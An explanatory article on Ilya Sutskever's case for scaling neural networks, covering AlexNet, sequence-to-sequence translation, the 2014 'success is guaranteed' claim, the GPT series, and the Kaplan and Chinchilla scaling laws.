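# Ilya Sutskever's case for scaling neural networks, from AlexNet to GPT-3

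## AlexNet: the first test of a bigger network on more data

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-wrote several of the papers behind modern artificial intelligence. According to The Robot Brains Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever explains the origins of deep learning*, he studied at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, then worked at Google until late 2015, when he left to co-found the research laboratory OpenAI. From about 2011, he argued that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, would perform far better if researchers made them larger and trained them on more data. AlexNet, an image-recognition network he built with Hinton and fellow student Alex Krizhevsky, was the first large public test of that argument in 2012.

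### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a connection strength, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The connection strengths are the network's parameters, and people usually measure a network's size by how many it has. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last layer gives ten probabilities, one for each digit.

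In supervised learning, a network learns its parameters from examples labelled with the right answer, such as a photograph of a leopard with the label "leopard". Training begins with random parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent. The training program runs the network on a few examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and calculates whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error. It then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with new examples. An algorithm called backpropagation keeps the amount of computation manageable by starting at the last layer and moving backwards, reusing the results for each layer to calculate those for the layer before. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains this process in more detail.

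### Why deep networks seemed untrainable

Backpropagation became popular in the 1980s and worked well on networks with few layers, but not on deep networks, which have many. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, described the common experience that gradient descent on deep networks slowed until it seemed to stop, long before the network had fitted even its training examples. Researchers at the time addressed this by first training the layers one by one, each on an auxiliary task that needed no labels, and then training the whole network together.

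In a 2015 podcast interview, which the newsletter Interconnects published as *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever recalled that around 2006 researchers widely believed that networks with ten hidden layers (the layers between input and output) could not learn. They had no theoretical reason to think otherwise, since no theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find a good solution in such a network. He said their mistake was to start with small random connection strengths, or weights, and pay too little attention to how small they were.

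For example, suppose two photographs differ by 1 unit at the input, and each layer passes on half of any difference it receives. After one layer the difference is 0.5, after two it is 0.25, and after ten it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The output is then almost the same for both photographs. Gradient descent can only strengthen a relationship between input and output that already exists, and here there is almost none. If each layer passes on 0.8 of the difference instead, about 0.11 survives the ten layers, roughly a hundred times as much.

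Glorot and Bengio (2010) measured these two factors in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*. The average was about 0.5 per layer with the standard random weights and about 0.8 with a corrected version, though their networks had at most five hidden layers. The standard method drew each weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. Weights in that range have a variance of 1/(3n), so adding up n weighted inputs cuts the variance of the signal to a third at every layer and its typical size to about 0.58 of what it was. For layers of equal width, the correction makes the starting weights about 1.7 times larger. Weights that are too large also cause trouble, because the signal then grows from layer to layer and training becomes unstable.

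Sutskever later tested how much the starting weights matter. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) trained a deep network to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, and varied the scale of the starting weights. The final error was 0.074 at their standard scale, 0.083 when they doubled the weights and 0.35 when they quadrupled them. When they halved the weights, training failed completely, with an error of 16. They concluded that earlier attempts had "likely failed due to poor initialization schemes". Good starting weights were not enough, though. The experiments also relied on momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next so that progress builds up in directions that keep lowering the error. On one benchmark, the error was 0.48 without momentum and 0.074 with the best momentum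 setting.

Sutskever said in the 2015 interview that neural networks would still not have been useful even if scientists had solved this numerical problem much earlier. They also needed more data and more computation.

### The Hessian-free optimizer

Sutskever traced his own conviction to different work on the same problem. James Martens, also at Toronto, blamed the failures of gradient descent on the shape of the error function, which in places resembles a long, narrow valley. Gradient descent bounces between the steep walls and moves along the floor so slowly that it appears to be stuck. Martens's Hessian-free optimizer also takes account of curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes, so it can take long steps along the floor. The full table of curvatures, the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of parameters and is far too big to compute for a large network, so the method extracts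 what it needs without writing the table out. Using this optimizer, Martens trained deep networks from random starting weights and got better results than Hinton and Salakhutdinov had in 2006 with layer-by-layer training.

While at Google, Sutskever told David Beyer in an interview that working on this optimizer helped him understand that if you train a very large and deep network on a lot of data, "you will almost necessarily succeed". In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever* (2020), he said that when Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch in 2010, Sutskever thought "this is it". He believed, based on the speed of human neurons, that about ten layers should be enough to recognize objects, but he doubted whether there would be enough compute (the amount of calculation available for training) to get a convincing result.

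Martens's paper is about optimization, or how closely a network can fit the data it already has. Sutskever himself took the further step from "deep networks can be trained" to "large ones with enough data will succeed". Both interviews took place after AlexNet had succeeded, when a hunch may seem more certain than it did at the time, so his actions in 2011 are better evidence of what he believed.

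### Who did what

The data came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and then Stanford, led the project against the advice of colleagues who thought it far too ambitious, and paid online workers to check the labels. From 2010 an annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. The 2010 winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%, and the best result published on the same images before AlexNet was 25.7%.

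Krizhevsky had meanwhile written unusually fast code for training neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), video game chips that carry out many calculations at once. He was using it on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny pictures. "I realized that his code was capable of solving ImageNet," Sutskever told Quartz in *The inside story of how AI got good enough*. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum, Sutskever believed that performance would improve with more data, so in 2011 he convinced Krizhevsky to train a network on ImageNet.

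Hinton supervised the project, though he resisted it at first. Quartz reported that he would have preferred a network that learned without labels. Krizhevsky extended his code to run on several GPUs, trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent a year adjusting and retraining it. After six months it only matched existing methods. Hinton later joked to the museum that "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work", and that he himself got the Nobel Prize. (He shared the 2024 physics prize for his wider work on neural networks.) Sutskever did propose using ImageNet, and Krizhevsky wrote the code and did most of the work.

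### The network and its results

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with eight layers of learned connections, 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each slides small filters across the image and applies the same parameters at every position. This suits pictures because an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears. In the last three layers, every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, so Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton split it across two. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images.

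The winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection.

| Entry or variant, 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up (average of several classifiers) | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| One network with an extra layer, first trained on all 15 million images | 16.6% |
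| Average of five AlexNets | 16.4% |
| Winning entry (average of seven networks) | 15.3% |

One AlexNet alone would have beaten the runner-up by eight percentage points, so averaging explains only a small part of the margin.

When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of AlexNet's middle convolutional layers, the accuracy of its first guess fell by about two percentage points, even though no convolutional layer holds more than 1% of the parameters. This is evidence that depth matters and that the parameter count alone doesn't capture a network's size. A version with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, small enough for one GPU, had a top-5 error 1.2 points higher, although it had about the same number of parameters. The network that first trained on all 15 million images beat the ordinary one by 1.6 points, but it also had an extra layer, and the published figures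 do not separate the effect of the added data from that of the added layer.

The authors wrote that their experiments suggested the results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". They added that performance had risen as they made the network larger and trained it longer, but that they still had many orders of magnitude to go to match the part of the human visual system that recognizes objects.

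### How much of the success came from scale

The forecast was bold for 2012, but it covered only image recognition with labelled data. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton fitted no curve relating error to size and made no claim about general intelligence, so reading a general theory of scaling into the 2012 paper is hindsight. They made a broader claim in the prologue to the 2017 reprint, writing that "with enough computation and enough data, learning beats programming" for complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues.

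Nor was AlexNet simply an old network made larger, although there is something to that description. Understanding AI points out that it differed little in architecture from the networks that Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwriting, one of which had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, a thousandth of AlexNet's number. But several newer techniques stood between the two:

- Rectified linear units replace the older S-shaped function inside each neuron with a simpler one, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with these units reached a given training error six times faster.
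- Dropout switches off each neuron in certain layers with a probability of one half at every training step, so that neurons cannot rely too heavily on one another. It roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially, meaning that it fitted the training images much better than new ones.
- Data augmentation makes extra training examples by cropping and mirroring the images and shifting their colours. The crops and reflections multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were of course very similar to one another.

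These techniques weaken the case for scale less than it might seem, because their main use was to make a large network workable. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older neurons, and that without the cropped and mirrored images, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller ones. Still, size and data did not produce the result by themselves, and merely enlarging LeCun's network a thousandfold would probably have given disappointing results.

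Researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs before AlexNet. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, described a fast GPU program for convolutional networks that learned their features from labelled examples, and Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, traces such attempts back to 2006. Dan Cireşan's group, whose network was called DanNet, worked in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, counts four contest wins in a row for DanNet between May 2011 and September 2012. The companion page *2012* lists the contests, which covered Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and the detection of dividing cells in images of breast cancer. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks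 for Image Classification*, claimed to match human performance on handwritten digits and traffic signs. The AlexNet paper cited the group's work and noted that AlexNet's two-GPU layout somewhat resembled one of the group's designs.

AlexNet used a much larger and more varied dataset than earlier deep convolutional networks, and was big enough to make use of it. Those earlier networks had already run on GPUs and won contests. Hsu argues that DanNet's victories did not change computer vision because they came on smaller datasets, whereas ImageNet did change the field. That fits Sutskever's view of data, but it is a judgement about influence, not a controlled comparison. Schmidhuber says DanNet won every contest it entered in those years, so by his account it never competed against AlexNet on ImageNet.

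The forecast about waiting for better hardware was soon tested. By 2015, the error rate of deep convolutional networks had fallen by a further factor of three, according to the epilogue of the 2017 reprint. The epilogue attributes this to better hardware and more hidden layers, but also to "a host of technical advances", so waiting for better hardware doesn't explain all of the improvement.

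## The 2014 talk: why success was said to be guaranteed

Two years after AlexNet, Sutskever was at Google, applying the same approach to translation. He and his colleagues Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le described the results in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). Sutskever presented the paper on 9 December 2014 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Montreal, where he had a 20-minute slot in *Oral Session 4*. He ended by claiming that a very big network trained on a very big dataset was guaranteed to succeed, which was a much broader claim than the forecast in the AlexNet paper.

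### How the translation model worked

AlexNet takes in images of a fixed size and gives a fixed number of outputs. Sentences vary in length, and a translation may have more or fewer words than the original. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le therefore used recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time and keep a running set of numbers, called the state, that they update after each item. They chose a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which is better than ordinary recurrent networks at learning connections between distant items. The model translates English into French as follows:

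1. The program replaces each English word with 1,000 numbers from a table that the model learns during training.
2. One LSTM, the encoder, takes in the words one after another. Its state after the last word consists of 8,000 numbers, which represent the whole sentence.
3. A second LSTM, the decoder, starts from those 8,000 numbers and gives each of 80,000 French words a probability of coming first in the translation.
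4. The program picks a likely word and feeds it to the decoder, which gives probabilities for the next word. This continues until the decoder produces an end-of-sentence marker.

In practice the program keeps several promising partial translations and extends the best of them. During training, gradient descent adjusts both LSTMs together to make the correct French translations more probable.

The design had precedents. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le acknowledged that Kalchbrenner and Blunsom were the first to turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers and then back into a sentence. Cho and colleagues had also built a similar pair of recurrent networks, mainly to improve an existing translation system. Sutskever's team gave each LSTM four layers and used the pair to translate directly.

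### The results

The model had 384 million parameters, about six times as many as AlexNet. Only 64 million of them were connections inside the two LSTMs, and the other 320 million belonged to the tables that convert words into numbers and back. Training used 12 million sentence pairs, with 304 million English words and 348 million French ones, and took about ten days on eight GPUs.

"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences they share with human translations. The baseline was a phrase-based system, the standard at the time, which translates short phrases using statistics from existing translations and then puts them together.

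| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One network, English words in normal order | 26.2 |
| One network, English words in reverse order | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Five networks combined, reverse order | 34.8 |
| Baseline's 1,000 best candidates, re-ranked with the five networks | 36.5 |
| Best system in the 2014 contest | 37.0 |

"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" describes its result as the first time a purely neural system had beaten a phrase-based one by a sizeable margin on a large translation task. It took five networks to do so, and even together they did not match the best existing system.

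The result also depended on a trick unrelated to scale. Reversing the English words, while leaving the French ones in normal order, raised a single network's score by 4.4 points. Suppose the English words A B C correspond to the French words X Y Z. In normal order the sequence is A B C X Y Z, and every English word comes three places before its French counterpart. With the English reversed it is C B A X Y Z, and the distances are one for A, three for B and five for C. The average is still three, but A is now next to X, which gives gradient descent an easy relationship to start from. Sutskever and his coauthors believed this explained the gain, though they said they had no complete explanation.

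The gain from the reversal required no extra parameters or data and was about three times the final margin over the baseline. Combining five networks added 4.2 points. If combining them had added as much without the reversal, the score would have been about 30.4, well below the baseline.

The paper also gave some evidence that larger networks worked better. Each additional layer reduced perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, by nearly 10%. But the paper reported no experiment that varied the amount of training data, so it did not directly test the claim about very big datasets.

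### The wording of the claim

The phrase "success is guaranteed" comes from a talk Sutskever gave in December 2024, when the same conference, by then called NeurIPS, gave the paper an award. He showed several of the 2014 slides and described the conclusion slide. According to *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, an unofficial transcript with some misheard words, he said that if you have a very big dataset and train a very big neural network, "then success is guaranteed". He was paraphrasing, so the wording on the 2014 slide may have been slightly different.

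Teaching slides from Toronto support the paraphrase and add some conditions. Guerzhoy (2016), in *Overview*, a lecture that credits its slides to Sutskever, used the heading "Success is guaranteed" above text saying that the network, the set of labelled examples and the GPU budget each had to be "large enough". It is not clear whether Sutskever or Guerzhoy wrote those conditions. They mean that no failure could refute the claim, because any failure could be blamed on a network or dataset that was too small.

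Sutskever was more careful in writing. A month after the talk, he published *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post on the blog of the machine-learning researcher Yisong Yue. He advised readers to get a large labelled training set and train a large, deep network until it solved the problem. "And it probably will," he added. He also admitted that nobody could know in advance whether a deep network would solve a given problem, although success on a similar problem was often a good sign.

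### The argument behind it

The essay sets out Sutskever's reasons at length. They amount to four premises:

1. Human neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds takes no more than about ten firings in a row.
2. Artificial neurons are similar enough to real ones that a large network with ten layers could do the same task, if its connections had the right strengths.
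3. Gradient descent can find those strengths from labelled examples.
4. With enough examples, a network that does well on its training data will also do well on new data.

If all four are true, a large ten-layer network with enough labelled data will learn any task that people can do in a tenth of a second, such as recognizing a face, an object or an emotion. Sutskever thought that even one person's ability to do such a task would be convincing evidence that a network could do it too.

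### Ten firings and ten layers

Sutskever told Beyer in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (2015) that he had seen a paper from the early 1980s on the argument from the speed of neurons. In the essay he called the argument's conclusion a plausible hypothesis and not a scientific fact, since real neurons might be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones. The number of layers needed depends on this. If it took five artificial layers to imitate one firing of a real neuron, ten firings would need 50 layers, and the best object-recognition networks of the time had 20 to 25.

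Sutskever had another reason to think that a few layers could do a lot. A network with only two hidden layers and a modest number of neurons can sort a list of numbers. This surprised him so much that he trained a small network to sort ten six-bit numbers. A circuit of ordinary logic gates with so few layers would have to be gigantic to do the same. This shows that artificial neurons are powerful, but not that they match biological neurons.

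Sutskever pointed out that the number of neurons needed in each layer cannot be astronomically large, because the brain itself has a limited number. This rules out solutions that need a separate neuron for every possible input, but still allows a network as large as the human brain, which has roughly 86 billion neurons, more than 100,000 times as many as AlexNet. He also claimed that networks small enough to train on existing hardware would often be sufficient. That claim came from experience with networks such as AlexNet and does not follow from the speed of neurons.

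The number ten had a practical origin too. Sutskever said in 2024 that he and his colleagues had talked about ten layers because that was what they knew how to train. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* summarizes talks that he and Jeff Dean, another Google researcher, gave in 2013. Both were confident that large ten-layer networks could match people at any perception task that takes 0.1 seconds, but admitted that the excitement about deep learning came from empirical results.

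Translation, the subject of the 2014 talk, fits the argument poorly. People take longer than a tenth of a second to translate a long sentence, and the model took far more than ten steps, because each LSTM ran through its four layers again for every word. Sutskever did not see this as a serious gap. In the 2015 podcast interview that Interconnects published, he called the extension from images to sequences "mainly a technicality", since the basic approach and the learning algorithm stayed the same. He also told Simonite, in *Ilya Sutskever, 29*, that the philosophy behind his image-recognition work could achieve really good results in translation. The BLEU scores are evidence that he was right, but they do not follow from the argument about the speed of human neurons.

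### Whether gradient descent finds the answer

In the introduction to the translation paper, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le wrote that if a good set of parameters exists for a large network, and the labelled data contain enough information, "supervised backpropagation will find these parameters and solve the problem". This is the boldest step in the argument, because a network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds.

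Sutskever knew that no theorem guaranteed successful training, and said in the podcast interview that its success was an empirical fact that researchers understood poorly. In the essay, he noted that finding the best network for some datasets is NP-hard even with only three hidden neurons, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. He wrote that gradient descent nevertheless "just solves it in practice".

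He also described a case in which training failed. The parity problem asks whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even. Sutskever trained networks to solve it for 25 and 29 bits but never succeeded with 31. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so someone who knows 30 of the 31 bits can only guess. He hypothesized that a network first picks up the most obvious correlations between input and output, then builds on those to find more complicated ones. Parity has no simple correlations to start from.

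This is a good counterexample to the sentence in the translation paper. A fairly small network can compute the parity of 31 bits if someone sets its connections by hand, and a computer can generate almost unlimited correctly labelled examples, yet training failed. Sutskever did not conclude that the task was impossible, and he wondered whether larger starting weights would have helped. He limited his claim to "problems that occur in practice", which presumably contain the easy correlations that parity lacks. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the third premise a generalization from past successes.

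### How much data is enough

Sutskever did have a theorem to support the fourth premise, and he credited it to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. Suppose training can choose among M possible functions. Once the number of training examples exceeds the logarithm of M by a small constant factor, every function's error on the training data will be close to its error on new data, and serious overfitting becomes practically impossible.

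Sutskever applied this to a network with N parameters. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32N) different networks, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 32N. If only about four bits of each parameter matter and the rest are noise, the logarithm falls to 4N. He therefore took as a rule of thumb that a network needs between 4 and 32 training examples per parameter, give or take a small constant factor.

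With 384 million parameters, the translation model would have needed between 1.5 billion and 12.3 billion examples, but it had only 12 million sentence pairs, or one for every 32 parameters. Counting each French word as an example, since the decoder has to predict each one, gives 348 million examples, or 0.9 per parameter, which is still less than a quarter of the minimum. The ratio rises to 5.4, above the minimum, only if the word tables are also ignored, leaving the 64 million parameters inside the LSTMs. But the model had to learn the word tables from the same data, so they should be counted. AlexNet, with 50 parameters for every labelled image, also fell far short of the minimum before data augmentation.

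The "small constant factor" makes the shortfall worse. In a standard textbook version of the theorem, keeping the two errors within 10 percentage points of each other requires about 50 times the natural logarithm of M examples, or roughly 140 examples per parameter with four-bit parameters and 1,100 with 32-bit ones.

Yet the model translated new sentences well. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives an amount of data that is sufficient to prevent overfitting, though a network may need much less. But the theorem cannot explain why this model worked. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Sutskever recalled the theory that a network won't overfit if it has more data than parameters, and called it "very incomplete", because networks with less data than parameters often don't overfit either.

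### A guarantee for labelled data only

All of these arguments concern supervised learning. The translation model learned from English sentences paired with correct French translations. In the essay, Sutskever wrote that learning was "completely impossible" without a large, high-quality set of input-output examples. He listed unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from data with no answers attached, among the unsolved problems and called it "completely mysterious and incomprehensible in my opinion as of 8 Jan 2015".

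He explained the difference to Beyer later that year. In supervised learning, researchers know they want a low error on new examples, and they know that a low training error on enough data will produce it. With unsupervised learning, he said, "I can't even articulate what it is we want". He wanted the model to understand, "whatever that means", and he could not name an important application in which unsupervised learning had yet made a profound difference.

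Sutskever took the problem seriously. He told Beyer that people hardly use supervised learning at all, since a child in class does not receive thousands of questions with answers attached, and a reader can finish a book able to do new things. He was convinced that the explanation was "right under our noses". Still, his guarantee left out the kind of learning he believed people mostly rely on, and a general claim that bigger networks lead to human-level intelligence would have to include it.

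### Sutskever's verdict in 2024

In his award talk, Sutskever said that much of the work had been correct, "but some not so much". He most clearly regretted the use of pipelining, in which he and his co-authors had put each layer of the LSTM on a separate GPU. It made training about 3.5 times faster on eight GPUs, but he now said it had not been wise. He also treated the LSTM as obsolete, since researchers had replaced it with a newer design, the transformer.

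Sutskever said the idea that had "truly stood the test of time" was that artificial neurons are enough like biological ones to make it believable that very large networks could do most of what people do. He added that people still learn better, because the brain works out how to rewire itself, while the best training algorithms need about as many data points as a network has parameters.

Looking back, Sutskever said the conclusion slide was in some sense the most important one because it was arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis, the view that scaling up known methods is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. He said one had to be "charitable" to say that events had borne it out, and in the same retrospective talk he predicted that the form of scaling then in use would end.

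In 2024 he also described the model differently, as a large autoregressive network, one that predicts each word from the ones before, trained on a large dataset of text. He said he and his co-authors had really believed that if such a network predicted the next word well enough, it would capture the correct distribution of whole sequences. The decoder did work this way, and the 2014 paper describes it as essentially a language model that also receives the source sentence. But in the 2015 podcast interview Sutskever had presented the same work as an extension of supervised learning, and he was not yet proposing to train a network on unlabeled text and expect general abilities to follow.

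## From labelled data to GPT-3: Sutskever's part at OpenAI

The recipe in Sutskever's 2014 talk required a large set of examples with correct answers. Such sets exist for translation, but not for most of what people do with language. At OpenAI, where Sutskever was chief scientist, researchers avoided the need for them by training networks to predict the next word of ordinary text, which led to the GPT series of language models. Sutskever argued early for making such models large and advised on the work. Alec Radford developed the first GPT models, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish worked out how performance improves with size, and Dario Amodei led the research on GPT-3.

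### Training examples without labels

A program can turn the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" into five training examples: "The" with the answer "cat", "The cat" with the answer "sat", and so on. The next word is the label, so nobody has to write one, and almost any text can become training data. In practice, the program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training makes the correct next token more probable, as it did for the decoder in the translation model.

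Sutskever had already used this technique in 2011, when he, Martens and Hinton trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of a text. They suggested that brute force alone might make a much bigger network better. Because the next token acts as a label, the arguments from 2014 give some reason to expect that a large network with enough text will predict text well. Those arguments don't extend to answering questions or summarizing articles, so expecting the network to do these as well required a further argument and new evidence.

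In a 2022 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, Sutskever gave the example of a network that has processed a detective novel up to the point on the last page where the detective names the culprit. To give the right name a high probability, he argued, the network must have understood something significant about the plot. He called this an intuitive argument and admitted that understanding is a nebulous concept. Prediction, however, is easy to measure and therefore to improve. This answered his 2015 complaint that he could not say what he wanted from unsupervised learning.

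The example makes it plausible that near-perfect prediction requires understanding, but not that training will produce it. Training minimizes the loss, the average over all tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, going from a one-in-ten guess to certainty about the culprit's name lowers the loss by only 2.3/100,000, or 0.000023, which is less than the network could gain from slightly better guesses about commas.

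Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised a similar problem in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He said that if scaling stalled regardless of architecture, he would suspect that common tokens were drowning out the rare ones that matter, though he thought this unlikely. He also pointed out that text is full of small tests, such as sums, or stories in which one character doesn't know what another has done.

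### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever found early evidence for the idea in 2017. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes an LSTM with 4,096 units that they trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Although the training data did not say which reviews were favourable, they found a single unit whose value showed whether a review was positive or negative. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's units, using labelled sentences from film reviews. It was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system.

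On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Sutskever said the sentiment unit appeared when they increased the LSTM from 500 units to 4,000. He thought a small network uses its capacity on spelling and grammar, while a larger one has some left over for meaning. Sentiment helps with prediction because a review that starts angrily will probably continue that way. But the network had trained only on reviews, and it did less well on other kinds of text.

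### The transformer and the first GPT

In an LSTM, information from the first word of a text must survive 99 updates of the state before it can help predict the 101st. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses a step called attention to combine information from all earlier tokens directly, weighting each by its relevance for each prediction. During training, it can also process every position in a text at once, which suits GPUs.

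Sutskever told Clearer Thinking that nobody had got recurrent networks to make good use of more than about a hundred words, whereas GPT-3 could use about 2,000. He thought researchers might still make recurrent networks competitive, but saw no need for it. He also used the transformer to qualify the view that only computing power matters, saying that "the only thing that matters are really good simple methods that scale".

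Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever used a transformer for the first GPT in 2018. It had about 117 million parameters, and they pre-trained it on roughly 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it, training it further on labelled examples of a particular task. It beat the best published results on nine of 12 language tasks. Unlike the sentiment network, which had been good at one thing, the same pre-trained network could be adapted to many tasks.

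The researchers also measured how much the transformer and pre-training each contributed. The average score across their tasks was 74.7. It fell to 69.1 when they replaced the transformer with an LSTM, and to 59.9 when they kept the transformer but skipped pre-training. Pre-training made the larger difference. However, the LSTM had only one layer, so the test does not show how well a bigger one would have done.

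### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019, Radford, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI released GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as the first GPT. Its training text came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-2 could attempt tasks without fine-tuning. For example, it produced a rough summary of an article when the researchers added "TL;DR:" at the end.

In a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei attributed this improvement to the breadth of the data. He recalled that the first GPT, trained on a narrow range of literary text, had not generalized well to other text, and that models began to generalize when they were trained on broad data from the internet. OpenAI increased the network's size at the same time, so comparing the two models cannot show how much of the improvement came from the data.

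*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which has almost the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

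GPT-3's main advance was few-shot learning. Users could put examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, in the input, and the model would often continue the pattern correctly without any change to its parameters.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions, % correct) | 4 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, score out of 100) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
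| Penn Treebank (perplexity, lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 | not tested |

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens, so comparing them with GPT-3 is a cleaner test of size than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3. In one task, LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. Putting examples in the input lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%, to 86.4%. The best earlier result was 68.0%. Yonatan Bisk and other critics had cited slow progress on LAMBADA as evidence that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

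Some tasks hardly benefited. On ANLI, where the model has to judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, GPT-3 scored between 34% and 40%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* concluded only that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer outside OpenAI, went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that GPT-3 supported the idea that simple networks would become ever more intelligent with enough computing power and varied data.

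### The scaling law

In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers of many sizes and fitted formulas to the results. If neither data nor training time is a constraint, the loss L of a network with N parameters is approximately

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N excludes the embedding parameters, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers. Ten times as many parameters multiply the predicted loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a 16% reduction whatever the starting size. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, for instance, lowers the loss from 2.38 to 1.99, which raises the typical probability that the network gives to the correct token from about 9% to 14%.

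The same researchers found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers, but the later ones less well. This fits Sutskever's explanation of why the transformer helped.

GPT-3 tested the formula well outside the range of the original experiments. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two orders of magnitude of compute and found only small deviations from it. Gwern had expected the curve to bend by about 100 billion parameters and was surprised that it did not. In a press statement with the same title as the paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI warned that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling".

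Particular abilities may be unpredictable even when average error falls smoothly. Amodei told Patel that researchers could sometimes forecast the loss to several significant figures, but that abilities such as arithmetic could appear quite abruptly.

### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how to divide additional compute between a larger network and more data. They found that the best network size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, the network should be 5.4 times as large, but the dataset only 1.9 times as large. Following this analysis, Brown and colleagues trained much larger models on fewer tokens than was usual. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter.

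In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind estimated an exponent of about 0.5. Under their rule, ten times the compute should go into a network 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times as much data, with around 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used about the same compute. If the rule is right, OpenAI would have done better to spend GPT-3's compute on a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

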